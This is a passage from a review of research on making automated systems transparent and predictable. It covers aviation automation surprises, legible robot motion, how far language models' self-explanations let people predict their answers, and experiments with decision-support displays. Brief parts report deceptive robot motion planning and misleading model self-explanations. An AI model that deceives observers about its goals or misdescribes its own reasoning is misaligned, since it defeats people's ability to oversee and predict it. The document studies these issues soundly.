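The researchers could see from the formula how much each bathroom added to the predicted price, and they used that to design flats the model would misprice. The same few numbers were transparent to specialists looking for a flaw, but much less so to members of the public working through a series of flats for a fixed payment of $2.50 or less. An estate agent might have noticed the three bathrooms immediately. The experiments show that being able to predict a model's output doesn't ensure that people notice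 when it is wrong. They covered only laypeople, one kind of model and one kind of decision, so they don't show that seeing a model's workings generally makes people worse at catching its mistakes.

### Why a visible mechanism feels understood

In the first of these experiments, people who saw the short formula were more confident in the model than people with the long, hidden one, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they followed the model no more closely. The second experiment did not reproduce the difference in confidence. There is better evidence that people overrate their understanding of everyday devices, a tendency Rozenblit and Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002.

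Rozenblit and Keil asked participants to write explanations and answer pointed questions, such as how a helicopter changes from hovering to flying forwards. They suggested several reasons why people overestimated how well they understood devices. One is that people holding a zip can work out some of its mechanism on the spot, and may mistake this for something they already knew. Overconfidence was greatest for devices with many visible parts relative to hidden ones, which fits this account.

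People also confuse one level of explanation with another. A driver who knows that the pedal works the brakes understands something about them, but may not notice that he can't explain how they slow the wheel. Hardly anyone asks him to, so he has few chances to find out.

Displays that explain AI models can produce the same illusion. Michael Chromik and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations of a model's individual decisions seemed clear enough to people without technical training until the researchers tested them, after which they were less sure that they understood the model. Even an explanation without content may reassure people. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment by Malin Eiband and her colleagues in which explanations that gave no insight into a system's recommendations earned about as much trust as real ones.

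A company that asks users whether they found an explanation helpful may therefore learn only that they liked it. Asking them to predict the system's next answer would test whether they had learned anything. Some explanations do help people make such predictions. Hatherley and colleagues describe a study by Wang and Yin in which explanations fitted after the fact improved people's ability to say how a model's output would change if its input changed. Hatherley and colleagues call this ability functional understanding, and argue that a doctor can have it even if the explanation doesn't reproduce the steps inside the model. Scientists likewise learn from idealised models that are strictly false. But the doctor may apply her prediction to a patient unlike those the explanation fits, and she can't tell from her functional understanding when she is doing so.

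### What different people want to know

A householder might not understand how her heating works and not mind. In *Breaching the Future*, Nilsson, Crabtree and colleagues (2019) showed 32 people pictures of Donald, an imaginary man whose home ran itself. In the positive version, the house kept him comfortable and stocked his fridge. In the negative version, windows opened for no apparent reason and the house sent his old car away for recycling.

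The participants wanted to know what such a house was doing, why, and on whose behalf. One wondered whether a company that recommended a new car was just trying to sell cars. Another imagined the house ordering a spare washing machine part because the choice suited the manufacturer. A complete wiring diagram of the house would not have settled either concern, because it wouldn't show who earned a commission. Nilsson and colleagues add that people expect the reasons before or during the action; Donald would have little use for an explanation after the car had gone.

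The participants were much less interested in mechanisms. One remarked that people live in houses they don't understand, unless they know what goes on inside a gas boiler. Another answered that people do understand the thermostat, "because it is really simple". But people often mistakenly treat the dial like a tap, which suggests that this answer was too confident. A third had just complained that her house was too cold and she didn't know why, which may well be a question about the mechanism.

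Nilsson and colleagues conclude that people have no practical need to understand the system's inner workings, which is plausible as long as the system functions properly. Their evidence comes from 20 university staff and 12 visitors to a technology festival, some of them designers and IT professionals, who discussed pictures of a house none of them had lived in.

People who build AI systems need to see inside them. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 employees of one large technology company. Each had built a prototype or working tool in which several language models, called agents, divide a task and exchange messages. One builder wanted to see what information each agent had at every moment, because a mistake could enter there and spread. Another wanted a log to consult after a failure, showing what information the agents had fetched, which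 tools they had picked and why. A program can reliably record which tool was picked, but the reason would often have to come from the language model itself, and its explanation may not match how it actually made the choice.

The builders thought that users needed something simpler. One observed that products come with a list of what they can do but very rarely a list of what they can't. Those working under strict compliance rules wanted records that would let an auditor reconstruct how the system reached an answer. Naik and colleagues warn that these needs can conflict, since the detail a developer wants may overwhelm a user, and a summary written for users may omit what an auditor has to check.

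Naik and colleagues interviewed only builders, so their study shows what builders believe about everyone else. Their list for users covers clear limits, grounds for trust and readable interfaces, but not the householders' question of whom the machine is working for.

One builder described the catch-22 of the title. Transparency matters for long-term trust, but customers deciding whether to adopt a system first want proof that it works, and ask how it works only once they depend on it. Another said developers, too, usually start thinking about transparency when something unexpected happens. But if a builder adds a log only after customers ask for one, there will be no record of the failure that prompted the request.

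## Projection: anticipating what the machine will do

Even a complete log records only what a machine has already done. To decide whether to step in, a person supervising the machine also has to anticipate what it is about to do. A clear view isn't enough for that. A driver looking through a clean windscreen sees where the other cars are now, but she predicts where they will be in three seconds from what she knows about cars and their drivers.

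Projection, the last of Endsley's three levels, means anticipating what happens next. Someone can read every indicator correctly and still be wrong about what the machine will do. Some of the clearest evidence of this comes from airline cockpits.

### Surprises in the cockpit

During the 1980s, airlines began flying aircraft such as the Boeing 757, whose flight management system could fly a whole route once the pilots had typed it in. In Wiener's (1989) survey of 757 pilots, about 55% of those with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that the automation still surprised them, and about 20% agreed that the flight management system had modes and features they did not understand. Wiener often said that the three most common questions on an automated flight deck were what the system was doing, why, and what it would do next.

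A mode is a setting that changes how a machine responds. In one airliner, pilots entered either a vertical speed or a flight path angle on the same display, depending on the mode, and 2,500 feet a minute looked almost the same as 2.5 degrees. Modes can change without a command from the pilot. If a pilot sets too steep a climb on a Boeing 737-300, the system switches from the chosen climb rate to a mode that protects the airspeed.

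*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) defines an "automation surprise" as the automatic flight system doing something the crew did not expect, or failing to do something they did expect. Woods and Sarter found the risk greatest when a system acts without an immediate instruction, its users have gaps in their mental models of it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

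In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993), 135 pilots of the 737-300 described times when the automation had surprised them. One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000. They did so but left the old cruising altitude in the computer. When the aircraft later reached the point where the display showed the descent beginning, it flew straight ahead, even though the autopilot and the descent mode were both on, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. By the time the pilots worked out why and started the descent, they were above the planned path, and the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to it.

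Sarter and Woods had sent the questionnaire to 887 pilots, but those with surprises to report may have been more likely to reply, so the replies can't establish how common such surprises were. The researchers therefore also ran an experiment. Twenty airline pilots each flew an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a 737-300, with an instructor as the other pilot. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in service, and the other six were finishing their training on it. During the flight, the researchers gave them tasks and asked what the automation would do next.

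Most of the 20 pilots had little trouble with routine work such as changing the route, but predicting what the automation would do was harder. Only one could list the whole sequence of mode indications that would appear during the take-off run, and only five knew the altitude at which the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available.

Just before take-off, the researchers asked how the pilots would abort at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the thrust levers to take-off power, so if a pilot pulls them back and lets go, they move forward again. Sixteen pilots described pulling the levers back and braking, but did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. Three of them realised they had left this out when the researchers asked about it directly. Of the four who answered correctly at once, one did not know why the step was necessary.

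Later, eight of the 20 pilots switched on the approach mode and were surprised that the aircraft did not start to descend. They had not first selected a lower altitude on the panel, and without that, the system holds the current altitude. These pilots knew which mode they had selected but not the condition under which it would start a descent.

Experience helped with some of these problems. Five of the six trainees typed in a new target at least once and then forgot to activate a mode that would act on it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But five of the eight pilots caught out by the approach mode were experienced. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Some pilots could recite a fact they had failed to use in flight, which Sarter and Woods call inert knowledge.

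The experiment was small, the pilots were volunteers, and their answers to questions may differ from what they would do in flight. A pilot who felt the levers creep forward during a real abort might hold them back. The scenario also packed unusual events into an hour, so the error rates don't describe an ordinary flight. They do show that qualified pilots could operate the system daily without being able to predict what it would do in situations they rarely met.

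Failing to predict what a machine will do matters most when there is little time to correct the mistake. In 1990, an Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore. By Sarter and Woods's account, the pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. This switched the aircraft into a mode that idles the engines and maintains speed by descending, though outside that 200-foot band the selection alone would not have started a descent. The crew discovered what had happened ten seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover from idle.

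Woods and Sarter found that crews usually notice such a misunderstanding from the aircraft's movement rather than from the displays. By then, they have lost the time a correct forecast would have given them.

### What a display can forecast

A designer might respond by displaying predicted outcomes with their likelihood and uncertainty, as the third level of the SAT model calls for. Chen and colleagues suggest that having the machine calculate the chances of success may spare the operator some of the extra mental effort that a fuller display demands.

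In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) designed a display for a simulated robotic mule that carries soldiers' supplies. The simplest version shows the robot's current status as it moves along a path. The fullest version also shows the areas that would help or hinder the robot, its projected status, and the uncertainty of that projection.

Likelihood and uncertainty are easy to confuse. Suppose a robot displays an 80% chance of getting through a wood. If it has succeeded on 800 of 1,000 similar trips, its real success rate is probably between 77% and 82%. If it has succeeded on four of five, the rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 96%. An operator who sees only "80%" can't distinguish the two cases, though in the second she would do well to send a scout ahead.

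The machine's forecasts are also of two kinds, those about the world and those about its own actions, and the person makes her own forecast of what the machine will do. Suppose a delivery robot reaches a park at six on a winter evening. It predicts that the gate will be open and that it will go through and turn left. Its supervisor knows that the park closes at five and that the robot waits ten minutes at an obstacle before turning round, so she expects to find it standing at the gate until ten past six. In this case, her forecast of the robot's actions is better than the robot's own.

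The SAT model places the robot's intended turn on the first level, with its plans, and the outcomes the robot predicts on the third. A display can include both without the supervisor forming an accurate expectation of her own, because she may not notice them or may take them at face value. The 737-300 crew saw a mark on the map where the aircraft was supposed to begin its descent. The mark was the machine's forecast of its own action, and it was wrong because it did not account for the requirement that the altitude in the computer match the aircraft's actual altitude.

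A useful forecast of a machine's actions therefore has to include the conditions under which it holds. Sarter and Woods suggested displays that trace the automation's past and predicted behaviour, but pointed out that the predictions would depend on future events. A screen that covered every possible event would be unreadable, but showing only the condition most likely to fail, such as "will not descend: cruise altitude 31,000", would have been enough for that crew.

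### Motion that shows where it is going

People also predict what machines with no display will do by watching how they move. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) argue that this involves two different inferences. Someone who knows that a robot is reaching for a cup can infer how its arm should move, while someone who doesn't know the goal has to infer it from the movement. Motion is predictable if it matches what the first watcher expects, and legible if it lets the second identify the goal quickly and confidently.

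A robot that moves as people expect also makes its purpose clear if there is only one object it could be reaching for. But if two objects stand close together, the most direct movement towards one looks for some time like a movement towards the other. The robot can remove the doubt by swinging its hand away from the object it isn't reaching for, although nobody would expect that detour.

The mathematics starts with a cost, C, which represents how inefficient the watcher considers a path. The path ξ runs from a start S to a goal G, and the watcher expects the cheapest one:

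expected path = the path ξ from S to G with the lowest C(ξ)

A path becomes less predictable as its cost rises:

Predictability(ξ) = exp(−C(ξ))

Legibility requires working backwards. When the hand has moved from S to a point Q, the watcher picks the goal with the highest probability given the movement so far. By Bayes' rule, which says how to revise a probability in the light of evidence,

P(G | path from S to Q) ∝ P(path from S to Q | G) × P(G)

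where P(G) is how likely each goal seemed beforehand. To calculate the middle term, Dragan and colleagues assume that costly paths are exponentially less likely and that the robot will finish by the cheapest route. The cost of the movement so far is the same whatever the goal, so it cancels and leaves

P(G | path from S to Q) ∝ exp(V_S(G) − V_Q(G)) × P(G)

V_S(G) is the lowest cost of reaching the goal from the start, and V_Q(G) is the lowest cost from the hand's current position. The difference is the progress the hand has made towards that goal. A path's legibility score is the average probability of the true goal over the movement, weighted towards the early part because a watcher gains little from learning the goal just before the hand arrives.

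For example, suppose two cups stand 40 centimetres in front of a robot's hand, one 9 centimetres left of centre and the other 9 centimetres right. Both are 41 centimetres from the hand and equally likely to be the goal. Each 5 centimetres of path has a cost of 1. The robot wants the right-hand cup, and the watcher guesses its goal when the hand has moved 20 centimetres forward.

On the straight path, the hand is then 4.5 centimetres right of centre. It is 20.5 centimetres from the right-hand cup and 24.1 from the left-hand one, a difference of 3.6 centimetres, or 0.73 in cost. The probability of the right-hand cup is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.73)), or 67%. The table compares the straight path with two detours, each made of two straight lines.

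| Hand's position halfway | Whole path | Probability of the right-hand cup | Predictability, with the straight path as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 cm to the right (straight path) | 41.0 cm | 67% | 1 |
| 12 cm to the right | 43.5 cm | 85% | 0.60 |
| 30 cm to the right | 65.1 cm | 95% | 0.008 |

The small detour adds only 2.5 centimetres and removes more than half of the watcher's doubt. The large one scores even better by this measure, but only because the formula assumes that the two cups are the only possible goals. A real person who saw the hand veer off to the right would probably think it was reaching for something else or had broken down.

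Dragan and colleagues tested the distinction on 432 people recruited online, who watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human reaching for one of two objects. To measure predictability, the researchers told people the goal, had them imagine the movement, and then asked how well the video matched it. To measure legibility, they asked people to stop the video as soon as they knew the goal. The direct movement matched expectations better, but the exaggerated one revealed the goal better. The two properties can therefore conflict when people watch actual movements, as well as in the formulas.

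Exaggerating a robot's movement makes its goal clearer only up to a point. In *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), a computer searched for more and more legible paths. People at first became better at recognising the robot's goal, but then the movement began to confuse them and they became less confident about it. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limited how unpredictable a path could become.

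The method also requires the robot's cost function to match what people consider efficient. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, call finding that function for each observer a key challenge. An observer may have firm expectations about how a human arm will move but hardly any about a machine with more joints.

Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, later had people work alongside a robot on a physical task and found that predictable and legible motion improved their performance, trust and comfort. The same work extends the mathematics to deception, because a robot that can calculate which movement will reveal its goal can use the same method to find one that suggests the wrong goal. Legible motion therefore helps people watching the robot only if its designers want them to guess its goal correctly.

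### Predicting a language model's next answer

People can try to predict a language model's answers, even though it has no arm to watch. The short formula for pricing flats let people work out what price that model would predict. No one can work out a language model's answers from its billions of weights, so users depend on explanations in words. One test of such an explanation is its counterfactual simulatability, meaning whether it lets users predict the model's answer when the question changes.

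In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Yanda Chen and colleagues proposed a way to measure how well a model's explanations help people predict its other answers. Suppose a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would infer that it will also answer yes to "Can penguins fly?" If it answers no, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though both answers are right.

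The measure has two parts. Precision is

precision = predictions that match the model's answer ÷ predictions that the explanation supports

Of ten follow-up questions, two concern bats and aeroplanes, and the explanation about birds gives the reader no basis for predicting their answers. If six of her predictions for the other eight are right, the precision is 6/8, or 75%. Generality is how varied the follow-up questions are. An explanation that lets people predict only the answers about golden eagles, bald eagles and sea eagles could have perfect precision but be of little use.

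Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on factual questions that take several steps of reasoning, and on judging which of two replies people would prefer. The models' explanations had low precision, and precision was not related to how plausible people found an explanation. Training a model to give explanations that people like would therefore not necessarily make the model easier to predict. Both models are now several generations old.

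In 2025, Marvin Limpijankit and colleagues extended the test from yes-or-no questions to longer pieces of writing. Explanations helped people predict how a model would summarise a changed news story, but left much more room for improvement for medical suggestions. The researchers thought the test might suit tasks that depend on skill better than those that depend on knowledge. This is plausible because a model can describe how it chooses what to put in a summary, while a rule about one illness reveals little about the model's knowledge of another.

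In 2026, Harry Mayne and colleagues reported more encouraging results in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, on about 7,000 changed questions about health, business and ethics. They measured the share of prediction errors that an explanation removed, so an explanation that raised accuracy from 80% to 85% would score 25%. The models' explanations of themselves scored between 11% and 37%. These were more useful than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that a model has some information about itself that an outsider lacks.

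However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were badly misleading, and a reader has no obvious way to pick them out. Other language models made the predictions, so the scores don't directly show how much the explanations would help a person. A reader can also predict an answer correctly without knowing how the model produced it. The model's description of carrying the one would have led a reader to predict the right sums, although the model had added the numbers another way.

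### When the past stops being a guide

Most people predict what a machine will do without any explanation, by assuming it will do what it did before. This works well while the machine and its surroundings stay the same. It fails when an update changes the machine's behaviour, and the name and screen may not show the change. Sarter and Woods's survey received 54 reports of the flight management system rejecting what pilots typed, more than for any other kind of problem except descents. The airline was using three slightly different versions of the software, so an entry that worked in one aircraft could fail in the next. The message "Invalid Entry" did not help pilots find the format that would work.

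An update can reverse a language model's behaviour. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked two versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. All 500 numbers were prime. When Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tried numbers that were not, they found that the March version nearly always answered that a number was prime and the June version that it wasn't, so neither was really testing for primality. Someone who expected the June version to answer as the March version had would have been wrong almost every time.

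A prediction can fail under new conditions even if nobody has modified the machine. A robot that has crossed a road 300 times without trouble could still have a failure rate of about 1 in 100, because a robot with that rate would complete 300 crossings without failing about 5% of the time. This estimate also assumes that the next crossing will be like the others. If all 300 were on dry tarmac, they are very little evidence of how the robot will perform on ice.

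A person's habits can also hide the conditions a machine depends on. A pilot who always selects a lower altitude before switching on the approach mode sees the aircraft descend every time, and has no reason to suspect that the mode wouldn't work without that step. Sarter and Woods found that pilots tended to stay out of trouble by relying on a few well-practised methods, and so didn't discover what they did not know. They recommended continued training, even for experienced pilots, in which crews could explore unusual situations without risk.

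Users of a language model can do something similar by saving a set of questions with the model's answers and asking the questions again after each update. This would catch a reversal like GPT-4's, but not a change in a situation that none of the questions cover.

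## What showing more does to people's work

Someone supervising a machine at work seldom has time to test it with a set of questions. She sees a recommendation and some information about how the machine reached it, and has perhaps twenty seconds to accept the recommendation or choose something else. Designers who add to this information expect her to accept more of the machine's good advice and reject more of its bad advice.

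She doesn't have to trust the machine more for this to happen. If a fuller display shows her that the machine makes a mistake every few minutes, her trust ought to fall. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, a 2023 paper on automated assistance, gives the usual reasoning that if people's trust matches an aid's reliability, and the aid is more accurate than they are, the two together should do better. The paper also warns that how much people trust an aid can differ from how much they rely on it, so researchers have to count what people accept and reject as well as ask how much they trust the aid.

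### Four outcomes

Suppose a dispatcher sends out delivery drones, and a program recommends one of two routes for each. Over 100 deliveries, the program recommends the better route 80 times. The dispatcher can follow or reject each recommendation, and the recommendation can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. Researchers call rejecting correct advice disuse and accepting wrong advice misuse. The table gives invented results for her current display and for two that show more information.

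| | Present display | Fuller display A | Fuller display B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts correct advice | 64 | 76 | 72 |
| Rejects correct advice (disuse) | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| Accepts wrong advice (misuse) | 6 | 12 | 3 |
| Rejects wrong advice | 14 | 8 | 17 |
| Right decisions | 78 | 84 | 89 |

Both fuller displays increase the number of right decisions, but display A does so only by making her agree with the program more often. With display A, she catches 8 of the program's 20 mistakes, down from 14. If the program were right only 60 times in 100, the same habits would give her 73 right decisions with display A, compared with 76 without it.

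Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, separates the two effects. Let H be the share of correct advice that she accepts and F the share of wrong advice that she accepts. Her ability to tell good advice from bad is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. With the present display, H is 0.80 and F is 0.30, so d′ is 0.84 + 0.52, or about 1.37. It is almost the same with display A (1.39) but much higher with display B (2.32). Her leaning towards agreement is

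c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

and a negative value means that she tends to accept. It is −0.16 with the present display, −0.95 with display A and −0.12 with display B.

### Choosing between unmanned vehicles

Many of the experiments use a task much like the dispatcher's. In 2016, Joseph Mercado and colleagues had people direct unmanned air, ground and sea vehicles with a software agent that proposed two plans for each mission and marked one as its first choice. Following the three levels of the SAT model, the screen showed the agent's basic plan, the plan with its reasons, or the plan with its reasons, predicted outcomes and their uncertainty. When people saw more, they used the advice more accurately without taking longer or reporting a heavier workload. They also reported more trust, although Skraaning and colleagues point out that this held only in particular blocks of the data.

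In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) gave 131 students 200 missions each. In each mission, they had 25 seconds to choose between two vehicles, which differed in how soon they would arrive, how easily others might spot them and how much fuel they would burn. The importance of each quality changed between missions, and hazards on the map, such as rain, altered the figures. A program recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time.

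In half the missions, the screen showed only how much weight the program gave each quality. In the other half, it also showed bars with the amount the program had added or subtracted for each hazard. If the program had overlooked some rain, the rain symbol was missing from the bar, so a student could catch the mistake by comparing the bar with the map. These are the averages for the 64 students who received no information about the program's confidence.

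| | Weights only | Weights and arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | 85% | 91% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 72% | 73% |
| d′ (telling good advice from bad) | 1.79 | 2.18 |
| c (below zero: leaning towards agreement) | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

The arithmetic display helped the students make nearly five more correct decisions per 100 missions, almost all by accepting good advice. They became better at telling good advice from bad, but also more inclined to agree with any advice, so they rejected wrong advice about as often as before.

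In 20 practice missions without the program, the same students had chosen correctly 84% of the time. With the program and the sparser display, they chose correctly about 82% of the time, so the program seems to have helped them only when they could see its arithmetic. This comparison is rough because the practice missions were few and came first.

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, had already used the task to ask whether disclosure helps as much with a good program as with a poor one. Their 193 participants completed 120 missions each, with a program that was reliable in either 65% or 90% of them. Everyone saw the program's final scores for the two vehicles, and half also saw how it had calculated them. Accepting a correct recommendation counted as a hit only if the participant also judged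 correctly whether the program's information was accurate.

Among people who saw only the final scores, those with the poorer program got fewer hits than those with the better one. Among people who saw the calculations, the gap was not significant. Seeing the calculations raised the overall hit rate from 88% to 94%, cut the time for a correct decision from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds and lowered rated workload from 57.6 to 53.0 out of 100. It did not change trust, which depended on the program's reliability and averaged 3.1 out of 5 for the better program and 2.3 for the poorer one.

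The calculations did not help people reject wrong advice. Participants who saw the better program's calculations rejected 65% of its wrong recommendations, while those who saw only its scores rejected 67%. Participants who saw the poorer program's calculations rejected 76% of its wrong recommendations. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people stop checking a program that is usually right, but they didn't track eye movements, so they can't rule out that participants looked at the calculations and misunderstood them. The 65% is also imprecise, because the better program gave inaccurate information in only 12 of the 120 missions, and not all of those led to a wrong recommendation.

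Other experiments with similar tasks have had less favourable results. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) reports that a fuller display made people quicker and less inclined to check the automation, but no more accurate. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which people with a fuller display accepted more wrong advice and became worse at telling good advice from bad. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* describes an experiment that cut the time for a decision from 25 seconds to 12. The fuller display still improved accuracy, but it did not offset the harm from the shorter deadline.

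These tasks always combine information with a recommendation, and the recommendation itself may discourage people from looking closely. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) describes an experiment that separated the two. Each participant completed some missions with recommendations and some without, and different groups saw different amounts of supporting information. People chose vehicles faster and more accurately with a recommendation but were worse at judging whether the information on the screen was accurate. Extra information significantly improved their choices only when a recommendation came with it. Leaving out the recommendation might therefore help an operator notice a faulty sensor but make her slower and less accurate at choosing a vehicle.

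### When one more reason is too many

Julia Wright and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory studied complacency, the habit of accepting a machine's advice without checking it. Their participants guided a simulated convoy while watching for threats and answering messages. An agent suggested route changes, about a third of which were wrong. One group saw only the suggestions, another also saw the agent's reasons, and the last saw both, along with how old the agent's information was.

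The people who saw reasons accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who saw none, but adding the age of the information made people complacent again. The age was relevant, since a report of an ambush means less if it is six hours old, but participants had to work out how much less while doing their other tasks. A model in which each level of disclosure improves on the last does not predict this reversal, which is one of the results that led Skraaning and colleagues to doubt the SAT model. The people who could see the formula for pricing flats also did worse than others at correcting an absurd price.

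### In the nuclear control room

Most of these studies used students or other novices on simplified tasks. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) studied licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the control room of a nuclear power plant.

Two of their three experiments concerned the many small automatic devices in a plant, such as controllers that hold a water level steady and interlocks that block unsafe actions. An interlock might stop a pump from starting while the valve in front of it is closed. Crews performed better when the researchers added displays showing what these devices were doing and what limited them.

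In the remaining experiment, the automation carried out operating procedures, the step-by-step instructions that crews normally follow themselves. It had its own displays to keep the crew informed, but the crew did not get the same benefit. Skraaning and Jamieson therefore warn against assuming that results for small devices apply to automation that acts as an agent, which is the kind the SAT model was designed for.

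One possible explanation is that the devices affect what the crew is trying to do. An operator whose pump won't start can use a display that shows an interlock is holding it. When a program takes over the whole procedure, the operator only watches and has no task of her own that the display could help with. The experiments can't confirm this, because the kind of automation and the display design changed together.

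### Confidence ratings and trust

An aid could also warn people when its advice is doubtful. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this with the other 67 students in their 2024 experiment. The program marked each recommendation as "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and the training explained that these meant 90% and 60% confident. The labels were accurate, since in every 100 missions the program was right in 45 of the 50 it marked as highly confident and 30 of the other 50.

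The students who saw the labels paid attention to them but did no better overall than those who didn't see them. When the program was highly confident, they accepted 91% of its correct advice and rejected 64% of its wrong advice. When it was only somewhat confident, they accepted 87% of the correct advice and rejected 74% of the wrong advice. So they agreed more when the program was more confident, but were no better at telling good advice from bad.

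The labels could have added little accuracy. At these rates, the students made about 44 right decisions in the 50 highly confident missions, and would have made 45 by accepting every recommendation. Checking improved accuracy only in the doubtful missions, where they got about 41 right instead of 30. Accurate labels like these could save people time by showing where they don't need to check, but they would raise accuracy much only if they led people to check the doubtful cases better.

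McGuirl and Sarter had more success in an earlier study of aircraft icing, which Tatasciore and colleagues describe. Pilots who saw a constantly updated graph of an aid's confidence were less likely to accept wrong advice than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But many of them made it a rule to reject all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right.

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested the effect of showing confidence ratings to people steering a simulated ship. A program called Caskade advised 56 students which way to turn to avoid a collision, and half of them also saw its confidence as a percentage. Those who saw the percentage followed the advice 75% of the time, against 72% for the others. The difference was not significant, and in a Bayesian test the data were about three times as likely if the ratings made no difference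 as if they made one.

These ratings were much less informative than the labels in the vehicle task. On the easiest problems, Caskade was always right but reported 75% to 80% confidence. On the hardest, it was wrong 41% of the time but reported 65% to 69%. A student who relied on the ratings would have trusted its answers to the hardest problems almost as much as its answers to the easiest. The result is therefore weak evidence about what accurate ratings could do.

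In another experiment with the same program, Pharmer and colleagues also compared people's ratings of their trust in it with how much they followed its advice. The correlation was 0.45, so trust accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in following. They cite a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens that found no significant relationship between trust and reliance across individuals. Changes in an aid's reliability also had more than twice as large an effect on trust as on reliance.

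Trying to correct people's trust directly has not helped either. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) describes an experiment in which the system detected misplaced trust and told participants to take their time and check the display carefully. These instructions did not make their decisions more accurate, but showing more about the program's reasoning did.

### What the reviews conclude

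The most favourable summary is Sargent, Walters and Wickens's *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (2023), which statistically pools the results of separate studies. Pharmer and colleagues report that it found a large benefit for the accuracy of people working with automation and a medium one for their speed. Disclosure also increased people's reliance on the automation and improved their situation awareness. Wickens is an author of both papers, so Pharmer and colleagues' account of the meta-analysis is not independent.

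Two reviews that describe the literature without pooling its results are also fairly positive. They are Bhaskara and colleagues (2020) and *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024). Tatasciore and colleagues cite both as evidence that fuller displays can help people use automation more accurately without slowing them down or adding to their workload. Bhaskara and colleagues also noted that researchers differed in how they turned the SAT levels into displays.

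Rajabiyazdi's 2023 *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* was more cautious. It pooled ten studies and could not conclude that disclosure improves task performance on average. This does not mean that disclosure has no effect. If some studies show clear gains and others show losses, the average can be positive but still too uncertain to predict the result of the next comparable study.

Skraaning and colleagues examined the SAT model and judged in 2020 that it was "premature" to accept it as either verified or validated. Verification means checking whether designers have built what the model describes. The displays implemented the model inconsistently, even when they came from the laboratory that devised it, and some presented information at the wrong level.

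Validation means testing whether the displays have the predicted effects. Task performance only sometimes improved from one level to the next. Workload seldom changed, and the results for trust were strong in some experiments and inconsistent in others. The results were weakest for situation awareness, which the model is meant to support. Three of the publications reported no results for it, and an experiment by Guznov and colleagues found no effect.

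Skraaning and colleagues also wanted a control group with none of the added information. An experiment that compares only levels 1, 2 and 3 can show that level 3 is better than level 1, but not whether level 1 is better than no added information. More recent experiments have not settled the dispute. Tatasciore and colleagues compared a display roughly at level 1 with one that added levels 2 and 3 together, so they couldn't tell which level helped, and they didn't measure situation awareness.

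The summaries disagree partly because the studies behind them differ in four ways:

- **Displays.** Gegoff and colleagues used icons and bars, and think this is why their participants became faster, whereas studies with written explanations have sometimes found that people slow down.
- **Tasks.** In the vehicle task, the display sets out sums that people would otherwise have to do in their heads. Watching a program run a nuclear procedure involves no such sums.
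- **Baselines.** The sparser display in Gegoff and colleagues' experiment already showed the program's verdict on each quality, while Tatasciore and colleagues' showed only the weights.
- **Measures.** An experiment that counts right decisions can find a benefit where one that counts rejected mistakes finds none, as display A did for the dispatcher.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as transparency. Sargent and colleagues counted raw data, confidence ratings and instructions about how an algorithm works, and we can learn little about any one of these from a pooled average. The evidence is best for graphical displays that do part of a calculation for people choosing between options. Even with these displays, most of the gain comes from people accepting good advice.

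### Overload, and letting people choose

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested people who had little attention to spare. Twenty-four qualified US Army aviators did four jobs at once on a simple cockpit simulator: turning off warning lights, retuning a radio when they heard their call sign, keeping a drifting circle on a target and balancing the fuel in two tanks. A program estimated their workload and could take over some of the jobs. The program explained its state and reasons on the screen in half the sessions and took over without asking in half, with all four combinations tested.

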